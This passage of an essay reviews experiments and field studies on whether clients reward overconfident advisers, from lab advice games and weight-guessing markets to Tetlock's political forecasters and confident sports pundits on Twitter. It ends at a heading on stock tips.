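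Accuracy mattered far more than confidence. Participants moved their estimates 84% of the way towards an accurate adviser's advice and 54% of the way towards an inaccurate one's, and the adviser's earlier confidence made no significant difference. Confidence raised participants' ratings of accurate advisers on qualities such as competence and reliability, but did not raise their ratings of inaccurate ones. The table shows these credibility ratings and those from a second study in which other participants also got free feedback.

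| Adviser | Credibility, first study | Credibility, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, always right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unconfident, always right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Unconfident, always wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident, always wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

The confident adviser who was always wrong was much less accurate than the overconfident experts people are likely to meet. Adviser B, who says "95% sure" and is right 65% of the time, would get five questions in a row wrong about once in 190 tries. Someone who really was right 95% of the time would do so about once in three million. The experimental results show that people punish gross overconfidence when they can see it, but not that they would notice B's.

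Participants also cared less about calibration than the hypothesis suggests. An underconfident adviser, who claims 30% confidence but is right five times out of five, is also badly calibrated. Participants rated that adviser slightly lower for this in the first study, but not significantly lower in the second. They mostly wanted advice that turned out to be right, which is sensible when a wrong answer costs them money.

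### When feedback is missing or costs money

The second study had 377 participants and used five photographs. One group got free feedback on whether the adviser had been right, a second group got none, and a third group could buy it.

Without feedback, participants moved their estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's advice and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's. The accuracy of the advice made no difference, since participants had no way to judge it. Giving more weight to a claim made with 95% confidence than to one made with 30% is reasonable in itself, but it was a mistake here because the experimenters had made confidence useless as a guide to accuracy.

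These participants gave confident advisers an average credibility rating of 3.54, well below the 4.41 that participants with free feedback gave to a confident adviser they knew had been right. But they moved their estimates just as far as that group did. A client may therefore tell a pollster they doubt an adviser and still follow the advice.

In the group that could buy feedback, each check cost one lottery ticket. Participants with a confident adviser bought an average of 0.63 checks out of a possible five, while those with an unconfident adviser bought 1.58. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser checked even once, compared with 53% of the others. The adviser's actual accuracy had no effect on how many checks people bought.

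Participants had some reason to check so rarely. A check was expensive, since they could win at most two tickets on a photograph. They also saw its result only after giving their final answer for that photograph, so it could help only with later ones. A check on the fifth photograph could not help them win anything. Checking confident advisers less even makes some sense if confident people are usually right, but it means that clients are least likely to check the advisers who overclaim most.

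Participants in this group again moved further towards confident advice (77% of the way) than unconfident advice (54%). The difference came from those who never paid for a check, who moved 83% of the way towards confident advice and 42% towards unconfident advice. Among those who did pay, the figures were 67% and 68%. The people who paid might have been more careful to begin with, so this comparison can't prove that the feedback itself reduced the effect of confidence.

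Most real clients resemble this third group more than the other two. They can often find out how accurate an expert has been, but doing so takes time or money.

### Advice that comes with a range

Advisers can admit to uncertainty without losing influence, at least if they express it as a range of outcomes or a probability. Gaertig and Simmons reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) that people rated confident advisers above those who said they were "not sure", but did not rate advisers lower for giving ranges or probabilities. When people had to choose between two advisers, more of them chose the one whose advice was uncertain.

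Gaertig and Simmons (2023) then tested whether people follow such advice in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, which reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Ten studies were about American sports, one was about deaths from COVID-19 and one was about other people's preferences. Participants first made their own prediction, then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. Some also saw a confidence interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the answer. For example, a model might predict that two football teams would score 45 points between them, with a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own number or the adviser's, and earned a bonus if the number they submitted was accurate.

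Adding the interval made people significantly more likely to follow the advice in seven studies, and slightly more likely in another four. In the remaining study they were slightly less likely to, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The effects were usually small, at about three percentage points. In the largest study that wasn't about sport, the one on people's preferences, the share choosing the adviser's number rose from 35% to 41%. Neither telling participants about the adviser's past performance nor making the advice worse changed the effect of the interval.

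Some of this effect arises because a range can show people that their own guess is far off, which has little to do with how they feel about uncertainty. In the study of preferences, participants whose own guess lay outside the adviser's 95% range chose the adviser's number 46% of the time if they saw the range and 36% if they didn't. Those whose guess lay inside the range were, if anything, a little less likely to choose it when they saw the range. But in two of the sports studies, seeing the range made even people whose guess lay inside it significantly more likely to follow the advice, so learning that their guess was far off can't be the whole explanation.

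The 2023 studies also don't show whether a calibrated adviser can compete with an overconfident one. Participants chose between an adviser's number and their own, and never between two advisers. Nor did any of the studies compare an honest range with a narrower one that claimed the same certainty. When the adviser's best guess was that 56 people out of 100 preferred politics to sports, some participants read that there was a 75% chance of a number between 50 and 62, and others that there was a 95% chance of one between 46 and 66. Both statements describe roughly the same uncertainty. A rival who wanted to seem surer would claim to be 95% sure that the number was between 50 and 62. (In practice both kinds of range were overconfident. The researchers had moved some of the best guesses well away from the truth, so the ranges contained the right answer only about 60% of the time, but participants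 got no feedback that would have shown this.)

Participants followed the advice equally often with either range, which suggests that they liked seeing a range but paid little attention to its width. If so, the rival's narrower 95% range might have done just as well. In Radzevick and Moore's experiments, where advisers did compete, clients favoured those who gave more precise estimates.

### Clients who distrust certainty

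People also differ in how they interpret confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

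Participants who did badly on the test took high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident advisers more expert, unless the situation looked predictable. This was true whether they judged one forecaster or chose between forecasters. So Adviser B might lose the more reflective clients to Adviser A but keep the rest, and such a market could support both kinds of adviser for a long time.

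Thoughtful people may not always be safer, though. Price and Stone found that students who scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy thinking hard, were more likely to prefer the overconfident adviser. The two results are compatible, since a person can enjoy thinking and still fall for the tempting answer.

Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. An adviser could even gain by being less confident on average, as long as their confidence varied more. This makes sense because an adviser who says "90%" about some questions and "55%" about others appears to know which ones are hard. Judging advisers this way would count against B, who says "95%" every time, but also against A, who always says "70%" and is perfectly calibrated. An adviser who knows nothing can vary their confidence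 at random, so a client would still have to check whether the 90% claims came true more often than the 55% ones.

### Confidence without a claim

In the experiments described so far, advisers mostly expressed their confidence in words or numbers. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, found that people who express confidence only through posture and tone of voice can keep its benefits even after performing badly.

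In the main experiments, participants chose a partner for a task of recognising emotions in photographs of faces. Participants' chance of winning a prize depended on both partners' scores. Some participants read statements from two candidates about how they had done in a practice round. The confident candidate claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people, which is overplacement rather than overprecision, while the cautious one expected to have scored below average. Other participants watched the candidates on video or met them in person. These candidates talked only about things like where they were from, but one sat or stood confidently and spoke firmly, while the other looked down and spoke softly.

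All participants then chose again after learning that both candidates had done equally badly or, in the laboratory version, that both had been average.

| Experiment | How candidates showed confidence | Chose the confident one before seeing results | Chose the confident one after seeing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, male candidates | In words | 68% | 40% |
| Online, male candidates | Posture and voice | 69% | 67% |
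| Online, female candidates | In words | 69% | 38% |
| Online, female candidates | Posture and voice | 71% | 66% |
| Laboratory, male candidates | In words | 60% | 37% |
| Laboratory, male candidates | Posture and voice | 66% | 65% |

The researchers argue that confident posture gives people plausible deniability, because nobody can say exactly what they were confident about. To test this, they had both candidates deny, after the results were known, that they had ever been confident in their ability. Participants rated how believable the confident candidate's denial was on a six-point scale. The average was 3.63 if he had shown his confidence through posture and voice, and 2.33 if he had stated it.

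Another explanation is that people find a confident manner so attractive that they forgive poor results. In a further experiment, all participants watched a man silently nod and tap fluently at a tablet next to a hesitant rival. Some believed that the men were doing the practice round, and others that they were rating products online. In the first group, the share choosing the confident man fell from 83% to 47% once they saw the scores. In the second, it fell only from 77% to 63%. So people do hold a confident manner against someone when they know which claim that person was confident about.

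An expert who sounds confident but gives no numbers therefore creates much the same problem as the intelligence analysts who wrote of "a serious possibility". The client has no stated probability to compare with the outcome.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree mostly because they differed in what participants could find out about accuracy. Confident advisers had more influence when participants learned nothing about accuracy or had to pay to learn it. When participants saw for free that a confident adviser or witness was wrong, they usually lost trust in that person.

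Price and Stone's students are the main exception, since they saw the results and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons. The students did not have to make predictions of their own and apparently earned nothing for choosing well, so they may not have paid much attention. Their overconfident adviser also exaggerated by only 15 percentage points and was right three times out of four, whereas the adviser in the weight-guessing task claimed 95% confidence and was never right.

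Adviser B falls between these two cases. Suppose B's rival gets the same 65 questions out of 100 right but says "65% sure" each time. B's forecast is closer to the outcome on all 65, so a client who remembers only which adviser came closer will prefer B. A client who counts B's mistakes and compares them with the claim of 95% will probably fire B within a dozen questions. Both clients have seen the same feedback, but it protects only the one who checks B's claims against B's results.

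The findings on ranges differ from the rest mainly because an adviser who gives a best guess and a range tells the client more than one who gives only the best guess. A witness who admits being unsure, or a candidate who expects to have scored below average, mostly gives people a reason to prefer someone else. Experts can therefore probably be candid about uncertainty without being penalized if they still give a clear answer and put numbers on their doubts. This is less certain when a rival gives the same answer with a narrower range.

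Apart from Radzevick and Moore's, these experiments can't show how competition affects advisers, because the researchers decided in advance what the advisers would say. An adviser who lost a client couldn't respond by sounding more certain the next time.

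## Experiments in which advisers compete for clients

An adviser who loses a client to a more confident rival can try to sound more confident next time. To test whether people do this, researchers have let participants choose how confident to sound and rewarded them when a client picked or believed them.

### A market for guesses about people's weight

Radzevick and Moore ran three experiments in which some participants tried to sell advice to others. In the first, advisers competed for customers. In the second, each adviser had a single customer and no rivals. In the third, advisers competed again, but some were better than others.

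*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a post on the investment blog Crossing Wall Street, reproduces a 2009 New Scientist article about the experiment. Buyers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before choosing, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had picked.

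The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers responded by giving increasingly precise answers as the game went on. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

That seems to conflict with Sah and colleagues' finding that an adviser's earlier confidence stopped mattering once people saw, for free, whether the advice was right. The results may differ because Sah and colleagues' advisers were either always right or always wrong, which is easy to notice, while volunteers guessing weights from photographs were probably right some of the time. Buyers also saw each adviser's confidence when they chose and had little other information. A real client could ask about qualifications or speak to former customers.

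The experiment with a single customer separates the effect of having something to sell from the effect of having rivals. Suppose a correct guess earns a buyer $5, advice costs $1, and the buyer would guess right 30% of the time alone. Advice is then worth buying from anyone who is more than 50% likely to be right. An adviser with no rivals who is 60% sure can make the sale by telling the truth, and gains nothing by claiming 90%. One who is only 40% sure has to overclaim to make the sale, but only needs to claim slightly more than 50%. If there are four advisers, though, the buyer will want the one who claims the highest number. An adviser who says 60% loses to one who says 65%, and any claim below 100% can be outbid, much as in a contest that only the best-scoring forecaster can win.

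The results fit this reasoning. Advisers were overconfident with or without rivals, and overconfidence helped them sell in both cases. But they were more overconfident when they had rivals, and New Scientist reported that the escalation disappeared when buyers were deciding whether to buy from a single adviser.

This doesn't prove that having a customer makes people overconfident, since people are overconfident even when they have nothing to sell. It is also unclear why rivals made the overconfidence worse. Advisers may have been trying to sound more confident than each other, or they may have been reacting to lost sales, which could be more common when there are rivals.

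In the third experiment, competition still drove overconfidence even though advisers differed in quality. A buyer who follows confidence loses little when all advisers are about equally good. When quality varies, buyers have more to gain from finding the good advisers, and good advisers have more reason to want buyers to trust their stated confidence.

Moore described the work at a psychology conference and said that following the most confident person often makes sense, because people tend to give narrower ranges on subjects they know well. When asked what a responsible scientific adviser should do if honest advice risks being ignored, he said he wasn't sure he had "a great answer".

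### Whether advisers believe their own claims

To tell whether advisers who overclaim are lying or sincerely overconfident, an experimenter has to learn what they privately believe as well as what they tell others.

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2017) reports an experiment with 288 participants in Munich. Everyone took a ten-minute intelligence test and joined an anonymous group of four. Half the participants, the "contestants", then learned that they would later meet four "employers" face to face and could earn €15 by convincing an employer that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half, who would play the employers, didn't yet know about the interviews.

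Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, using a bet that gave them the best chance of winning €3 if they reported their true belief. The true average had to be 50%, since two of every four people are in the top two. Contestants put their chances at 62.0% on average and the others at 57.8%. In a repeat with 400 new participants, the averages were 60.8% and 54.4%. Expecting to have to persuade somebody therefore made people more confident in private, even though this made them slightly more likely to lose the bet.

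This is overplacement, and the result may not carry over fully to overprecision, though Soldà and colleagues found a similar effect for overestimation.

Contestants then got a clue about their rank that was right three times in four, and estimated their chances again. In interviews lasting a few seconds, they could say just one sentence, giving the percentage chance that they were in the top two. Most stated a higher chance than they believed. The study's regression results imply an average claim of about 74%.

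| | Average chance of being in the top two |
|---|---|
| Truth | 50% |
| Private belief of people who didn't expect to be interviewed | 55% |
| Private belief of contestants | 58% |
| What contestants told employers | About 74% |

The contestants therefore didn't believe about two thirds of their own exaggeration. Expecting the interviews accounted for only about four points of the rest. A client who could make advisers bet on their claims would remove most, but not all, of the exaggeration in this experiment.

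The part that contestants did believe seems to have helped them. Because the clue was sometimes wrong, two contestants with the same true rank could get different clues and differ in confidence by chance. Schwardmann and van der Weele used these chance differences to estimate that each extra percentage point of private confidence raised an employer's rating of the contestant by about 0.3 points. Much of this effect remained when they compared contestants who made the same claim, so the more confident ones probably also had a more convincing manner.

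Employers had to give their four contestants ratings that added up to 200%, so one contestant's rating could rise only if another's fell. If all four exaggerated equally, none would gain.

In the second experiment, some contestants learned about the interviews only after giving their private estimates. They did just as well in the interviews as those who had been told earlier, and afterwards the two groups were about equally confident. The researchers think the late group's confidence rose to match the other group's as soon as they heard about the interviews. If so, people can talk themselves into extra confidence within minutes, and employers would rarely meet a candidate who hadn't already done so.

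People who scored high on a measure of social dominance were very confident whether or not they expected an interview, while the least dominant became about 12.5 percentage points more confident when they expected one. So some people may already be overconfident when they enter the market, while others may become overconfident when they have to sell themselves.

### Advisers who have been passed over

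In the first section's game about a coin hidden in a black or white urn, Hertz and colleagues found that advisers exaggerated more when the client was ignoring them. They exaggerated most when they had recently done better than their rival but the client still preferred the rival.

The client picked an adviser before hearing that round's advice, so a confident claim could help an adviser win the next round but not the current one. In three of the four groups, computer programs played the rival and the client. Participants in one of these groups earned a bonus each time the client chose them, and those in the other two earned a fixed amount. The fourth group was 16 sets of three people playing each other. The same pattern appeared in all four groups, so it didn't depend on the bonus or on how the researchers had programmed the client.

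About a third of the advisers in the computerised versions did the opposite, sounding surer when the client had chosen them than when the client ignored them. These advisers tended to worry more about others' disapproval, although the correlation was weak (0.25). A market could therefore silence some candid advisers while making others sound surer.

Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, worked out mathematically what an ignored adviser should do. In their model, the client gives each adviser a weight and, after every bet, multiplies it by the square of the probability the adviser gave to the winning colour. The client then hires the adviser with the greater weight.

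Suppose the favourite has a weight of 0.8, the ignored adviser has 0.2, and the client has one choice of adviser left to make. The favourite gives black a 56% chance, and white wins. The favourite's weight falls to 0.8 × 0.44², or about 0.16. If the ignored adviser had given white a 56% chance, their weight would fall to 0.2 × 0.56², or about 0.06, and the client would still ignore them. If they had claimed to be certain of white, their weight would stay at 0.2 and they would win the client. If black had won, the client would have ignored them whatever they had said.

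An adviser whom clients ignore therefore has little to lose from an extreme claim, while the favourite does best by staying moderate and close to the evidence. This could also explain why unknown commentators often make bolder predictions than established ones, though the paper's examples are political underdogs.

Kurvers and colleagues then tested whether this works on real clients, in seven experiments with 802 participants. Clients chose between two computerised advisers over 20 rounds. One always reported the evidence honestly. The other did too, except when the client had not chosen it and the evidence was weak. It then recommended the opposite of the colour the evidence favoured, with medium confidence. Its recommendations were never more likely to be right than the honest adviser's.

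Clients still came to prefer the dishonest adviser. The effect was statistically significant in all but one experiment, and was largest when the evidence was weakest. Groups of five who voted on which adviser to follow made the same mistake, and so did pairs who talked it over. Individual clients were most likely to switch after losing a bet in which the ignored adviser had recommended the other colour. They noticed when the ignored adviser would have been right, but gave too little weight to the times it would have been wrong.

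This shows that an adviser can win clients without being more accurate, but it doesn't test overconfidence alone, because the dishonest adviser lied about which colour was more likely. Kurvers and colleagues think it succeeded mainly by disagreeing with the favourite. An adviser who agreed with the favourite but sounded surer might not have gained as much.

### Whether clients learn to see through it

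Clients could protect themselves by learning how advisers behave and adjusting for it, and economic models often assume that they do. But participants weren't very good at this when Meloso and colleagues tested the theory that experts side with the consensus to look well informed.

In each round, a "reporter" saw whether the outer shell of a ball was blue or orange, but couldn't see its core, which could be either colour. Half the time the shell was certain to match the core, and half the time its colour was unrelated to the core's. The reporter didn't know which kind of ball it was. An "evaluator" heard the reporter's message, saw the core, and estimated the probability that the reporter had been well informed. The reporter earned up to €1, in proportion to that estimate.

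Most cores were blue, so blue was the consensus. Reporters who saw a blue shell had to say so, but those who saw an orange shell could say blue instead.

When eight in ten cores were blue, a reporter who saw an orange shell should still have put the chance of a blue core at 57%. Saying blue was the better way to look well informed, whatever evaluators believed about reporters' honesty. Experienced reporters chose to be honest only 37% of the time.

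When six cores in ten were blue, an orange shell meant that the core was 67% likely to be orange. If evaluators trusted reporters, a reporter who saw orange could expect 44 cents for saying so and 22 cents for saying blue. But if evaluators assumed that everyone said blue regardless, they would learn nothing from a report of blue and would put the chance that the reporter was well informed at 50%, whatever the core turned out to be. Saying blue would then earn a guaranteed 50 cents. Honesty was therefore worthwhile only if evaluators expected it. Reporters were honest 49% of the time.

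Reporters were honest more often, about 66% of the time, when they knew the evaluator was a computer that believed everything they said. So some of the dishonesty in the original game came from reporters' uncertainty about whether evaluators would trust them. Character also mattered, since about 30% of reporters were usually honest in both versions, even where it cost them money, while 41% usually hid an orange shell in both.

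Evaluators judged reporters too harshly for some mistakes. When eight cores in ten were blue and a reporter wrongly said blue, evaluators thought on average that there was a 30% chance that the reporter had been well informed. An evaluator who knew how reporters were behaving would have said 44%, because many reporters who said blue had seen orange and said blue only because it was more likely. Evaluators seem to have taken accurate reports for honest ones. As a result, saying blue after seeing an orange shell was still profitable, but somewhat less so than it would have been with better judges.

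These reporters had no rivals and couldn't state how sure they were, so the experiment provides little evidence about overclaiming. But if a whole profession behaved like them, its members would appear to agree more than they did, and clients would be too confident in the consensus.

In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) studied the buyers instead. Their 307 participants guessed the colours of balls with help from computerised advisers. Each adviser was equally likely to be right every time or only half the time. The first piece of advice was free. Participants then decided whether to buy advice from the same adviser for a second guess. A correct guess paid 100 times the price of the advice.

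In one version, seven balls in ten were green. The chance that an adviser was perfect rose from 50% to 58% if their first advice was green and fell to 38% if it was blue. Buying more advice was worthwhile only after green, but participants bought about as often after blue. Roughly half didn't change their opinion of the adviser, although the researchers didn't pay them for accurate opinions. Between 22% and 34% bought either all the advice on offer or none. The others tended to repeat what they had done in the previous round if their guess had been right, even though the advisers were new each round.

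In Bregolin and colleagues' experiment, an adviser would have gained no business by siding with the consensus, contrary to what the reputation models assume. But the buyers chose before seeing the outcome, while the evaluators in the other experiment had already seen it. People may not think better of an expert for agreeing with the consensus but still think better of one who turns out to be right, and siding with the consensus is often the safest way to be right.

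The buyers also relied on the advice they bought, whether or not they had good reason to trust the adviser. Such clients would do little to penalize an overconfident expert, even when they had the information to do so.

### How far the results apply to real markets

The sums of money in these experiments were small. Meloso and colleagues' reporters earned about €36 for two and a half hours. Advisers in the urn game exaggerated even for a fixed payment, so they evidently don't need large rewards to overclaim, but larger rewards might tempt more of them. Higher stakes could also make clients more careful. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), which studied a game show, found that contestants asked for advice more often when more money was at stake and gave it relatively high weight, but their estimates hardly improved as a result. The study didn't compare confident advisers with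 cautious ones, but it gives little reason to expect that high stakes alone will make people good at using advice.

Many participants were in university laboratories, and probably few had much practice buying or selling advice. Unlike the buyers in these experiments, a pension fund can hire specialists to check an adviser's record. But professional advisers have had years to learn what clients like to hear, so it's hard to say whether clients or advisers gain more from experience.

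The games lasted only eight or 20 rounds, but clients usually learned the right answer within minutes. Someone choosing a pension adviser may not see eight clear results in a lifetime, so in this respect the experiments probably make it too easy for clients to catch overclaiming.

They may also make it too hard in another way, because real advisers can acquire a reputation among people they have never met. Meloso and colleagues matched each reporter with a random evaluator in every round, so no reporter could build a good name. In Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers told clients how much jars of coins were worth, and stood to gain from talking up one of the jars. They slanted their estimates less when clients could rate them. Ratings did not have this effect when advisers had to disclose their conflict of interest, apparently because clients then expected a slanted estimate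 anyway.

The biggest limitation of these experiments is that no adviser could go out of business. An adviser who sold nothing in one round was back in the next, and no newcomers arrived to copy whoever was doing best. The experiments show that people will exaggerate to win clients, and that they exaggerate more when they have rivals. They were too short to show whether overconfident advisers drive candid ones out of a profession over the course of their careers.

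## Records of media pundits and their audiences

Television commentators and newspaper columnists rarely say anything precise enough to check, so audiences can follow them for decades, as they often do, without learning who tends to be right. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2006), the psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by privately asking experts for the probabilities of future events and comparing their answers with what happened.

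### Two decades of political forecasts

Tetlock had the idea of collecting experts' forecasts at 30, while listening to renowned experts on a committee discuss the Soviet Union. They contradicted one another, and no counterargument changed their minds. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he then collected forecasts from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years' experience in their specialties. The project ran for about 20 years.

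According to *Experts make bad predictions* (2006), most of the questions offered three possible futures: no change, more of something, such as economic growth, or less of it. Jason Collins's notes on the book, *Expert Political judgment*, give the example of whether an economy would grow by less than 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or more than 3.25%. Experts rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10.

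Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, which is how well an expert separates things that happen from things that don't. An expert who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance could be well calibrated but would get no credit for discrimination.

Descriptions of the study give two different totals. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, count 82,361 forecasts, while Dan Gardner and Tetlock, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), mention "some 28,000 predictions". Both are probably right, with the first total counting probabilities and the second counting answers. An expert gave three probabilities when answering a question with three possible outcomes, so if every question had three, 82,361 probabilities would make about 27,450 answers. The total would be 28,000 if about 1,600 answers were to questions with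 only two possible outcomes, such as whether a war would break out.

The experts beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but they barely did better than giving every outcome an equal chance, and they did slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. A client would need about 25 such claims, all with clear outcomes, to have an 80% chance of noticing that much overconfidence.

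The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *Tackling Tetlock* that the questions Tetlock asked experts were unusually hard. If so, the experts may be more accurate on the questions people normally ask them. Hard questions could also have made the experts look more overconfident than usual, since Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks.

Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part, so they had no audience to impress when they gave their probabilities. Much of their overconfidence was therefore probably sincere. They may have exaggerated further on television, where Tetlock wasn't scoring them.

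### Hedgehogs and foxes

How well the experts did depended on how they thought. Their qualifications, political ideology and access to classified information made little difference. Tetlock took his names for two styles of thinking from an ancient Greek line that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin had made famous: "the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing".

Hedgehogs apply one theory, such as Marxism, libertarianism or environmentalism, to everything. In Tetlock's study, they were far more likely than foxes to call something "certain" or "impossible". Foxes draw on many ideas, grant that their opponents have a point, and often say "however". Most experts fell between these extremes.

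Foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs and better at discrimination. They beat random guessing and sometimes beat the rule that predicted more of the same, though not by much. Hedgehogs lost to random guessing. When an outcome surprised them, hedgehogs changed their minds by 19% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, compared with about 59% for foxes. But Tschoegl and Armstrong note that Tetlock could push more foxes than hedgehogs into giving probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

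The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in the Cato Unbound exchange. He argued that nobody can forecast events like next year's unemployment rate. He thought it more useful to ask what a given policy would change, and argued that a few firm principles answer that question better than an open mind does. Gardner and Tetlock thought this claim was worth testing but very hard to test, since people can check a forecast about a policy only if a government adopts the policy.

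The worst overclaiming was about the distant future. In a newspaper article about the project, Tetlock described "boomsters", who on average gave a 65% chance to rosy ten-year scenarios such as the Dow Jones index reaching 36,000, and "doomsters", who on average gave a 70% chance to bleak ones such as the break-up of Canada. The rosy scenarios happened 15% of the time and the bleak ones 12%. Stating those average probabilities every time would have given the experts Brier scores of about 0.38 and 0.44, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying "50%". These figures come from only one period of history, though, and boomsters might have been more accurate in a better one.

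Tetlock thinks television favours hedgehogs. In his hypothetical example, a producer books a guest who says that radical Islamists will seize control of Saudi Arabia and send oil prices soaring over one who balances the arguments and concludes that things will probably stay as they are.

The first guest is more certain but also predicts something more exciting. A third guest might be 97% sure that there will be no coup, and the producer probably wouldn't book them either. So producers may want drama more than certainty. Drama and overconfidence often go together, because dramatic events are usually unlikely, and anyone who regularly predicts them with conviction will be overconfident. But if producers do want drama, a calibrated expert can't get booked just by sounding surer.

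### Whether famous experts forecast worse

Many people remember the book for finding that famous experts are less accurate. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes Louis Menand's review in The New Yorker, which reported that the better known experts are, "the less reliable their guesses about the future are likely to be". *Punditry and Cognitive Bias* (2005) quotes Menand's conclusion that the system of expertise "rewards bad judgments over good ones".

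In a sentence quoted by The New Atlantis, Tetlock wrote only that "experts in demand were more overconfident than their colleagues". Overconfident experts aren't necessarily wrong more often, so the famous experts may have picked the right outcome as often as the obscure ones.

The book also reports that experts who thought in a more balanced way, measured by how readily they framed arguments in terms of "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less well known (0.28). Both relationships are modest. If balance and fame each follow a bell curve, about 59% of the less balanced half of the experts would be among the better-known half, compared with 41% of the more balanced half.

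The two correlations are also weak evidence that fame and overconfidence go together. If style of thinking were the only link between them, their correlation would be about 0.37 × 0.28, or 0.10. Tetlock's direct comparison of in-demand experts with their colleagues is better evidence.

Even if famous experts are more overconfident, the media may not be entirely responsible. Tetlock cautioned that overconfident experts may attract attention because they are more quotable, but may also be more likely to seek attention. Only the first explanation would mean that the market rewards overconfidence. If overconfident people send in more articles and answer more calls from journalists, they would become better known even if editors picked contributors at random from those willing. Fame might also make people overconfident.

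Tetlock has sometimes made claims that go beyond the book's correlations. In his newspaper article, he wrote that hedgehogs make more mistakes but "pile up more hits on Google", and that the qualities that make foxes more accurate also make them less popular. Moore (2013) was more cautious, writing in *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results* that the pundits who give the most interesting interviews get more coverage, and that being interesting is only weakly correlated with accuracy. The safest reading is that the media do little to select for accuracy and probably give some advantage to overconfidence.

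### Baseball predictions on Twitter

Tetlock's study couldn't separate the tastes of audiences from those of producers. In *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) tried to do so using Twitter, where people choose for themselves whom to follow. They studied predictions about sport because these are soon proved right or wrong, whereas someone who recommends a stock can always say it needs more time.

Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, Smith and Wooten collected every tweet that mentioned a team, more than a billion in all. A program searched these for phrases that predicted a winner and found 1.6 million predictions. Smith and Wooten then judged how confident each prediction sounded by its verb, using an existing ranking of verb strength. They counted a prediction that the Bears would "destroy" the Dogs as confident, but not one that the Bears would "beat" them.

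The study classed people who claimed sports expertise as professionals if Twitter had verified their accounts, which it did for people famous from television, radio or newspapers, and as amateurs if it hadn't. The study then estimated how an account's follower count varied with its accuracy and confidence, controlling for its age, how often it tweeted and how much it engaged with other users. The averages in the table come from Brad Gagnon's news report on the study, *Incredibly depressing study finds that sports pundits are better off being confident*.

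| | Professionals | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were right | 47% | 45% |
| Average confidence score (from 0 to 1) | 0.480 | 0.313 |
| Extra followers associated with perfect accuracy | 3.5% | 7% |
| Extra followers associated with consistent confidence | Almost 17% | Almost 20% |

Confidence therefore seems to matter about five times as much as accuracy for professionals and three times as much for amateurs. But nobody who makes many predictions gets every playoff game right, so the figures for perfect accuracy extrapolate far beyond what typical pundits achieve. More realistic changes have small effects. If the benefits rise steadily from a score of zero, a professional with 100,000 followers would have about 350 more followers after becoming ten percentage points more accurate, and about 1,700 more after sounding confident ten percentage points more often.

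The comparison also understates the effect of accuracy, because a few weeks of baseball predictions are a poor measure of a pundit's skill. Smith and Wooten's list of well-known accounts includes that of the broadcaster Mike Greenberg, who got 15% of his 13 predictions right. Luck alone would typically move a score based on 13 games by about 14 percentage points. People had been deciding for years whether to follow these accounts, so they were presumably responding to a much longer record than the one in the data.

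This kind of noise makes real effects look smaller, probably more so for accuracy than for confidence. Suppose that pundits' long-run accuracy typically differs from the average by only five points, because baseball is hard to predict, while their long-run confidence differs by 20 points, because some people are much more emphatic than others. With 13 predictions each, the estimates from a simple regression would be about 12% of the true effect of accuracy and 68% of the true effect of confidence. If perfect accuracy and consistent confidence each brought 25% more followers, the estimates would be about 3% and 17%, almost exactly the published figures for professionals. These assumptions are invented, but they show that the published result could arise even if followers cared about accuracy as much as confidence.

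The measure of confidence has problems too. Smith and Wooten acknowledge that they measured only how confident people sounded. But "destroy" also describes a bigger win than "beat", and a fan could be almost certain of a narrow win. "Destroy" is also a livelier word, and people who write vividly may attract followers for that reason. The study didn't control for how entertaining people were or which team they supported.

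Smith and Wooten argue that the results for amateurs show the television networks are not to blame. Amateurs have no network to please, yet the more confident ones still have more followers, so they conclude that demand for confidence must come from the public. If the correlation reflects what followers want, this does show that the public's taste doesn't depend on producers, but producers could still add to the effect. Professionals scored much higher than amateurs for confidence but were only two percentage points more accurate. This would be expected if networks hired people for sounding sure, but also if confident amateurs were more likely to build an audience and turn professional.

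A stronger study would follow the same accounts for years to test whether they lost followers after bad predictions. Stock pickers on social media are better suited to this, because checking their picks against market prices gives a long record for each of them.

### Stock tips on Mad Money

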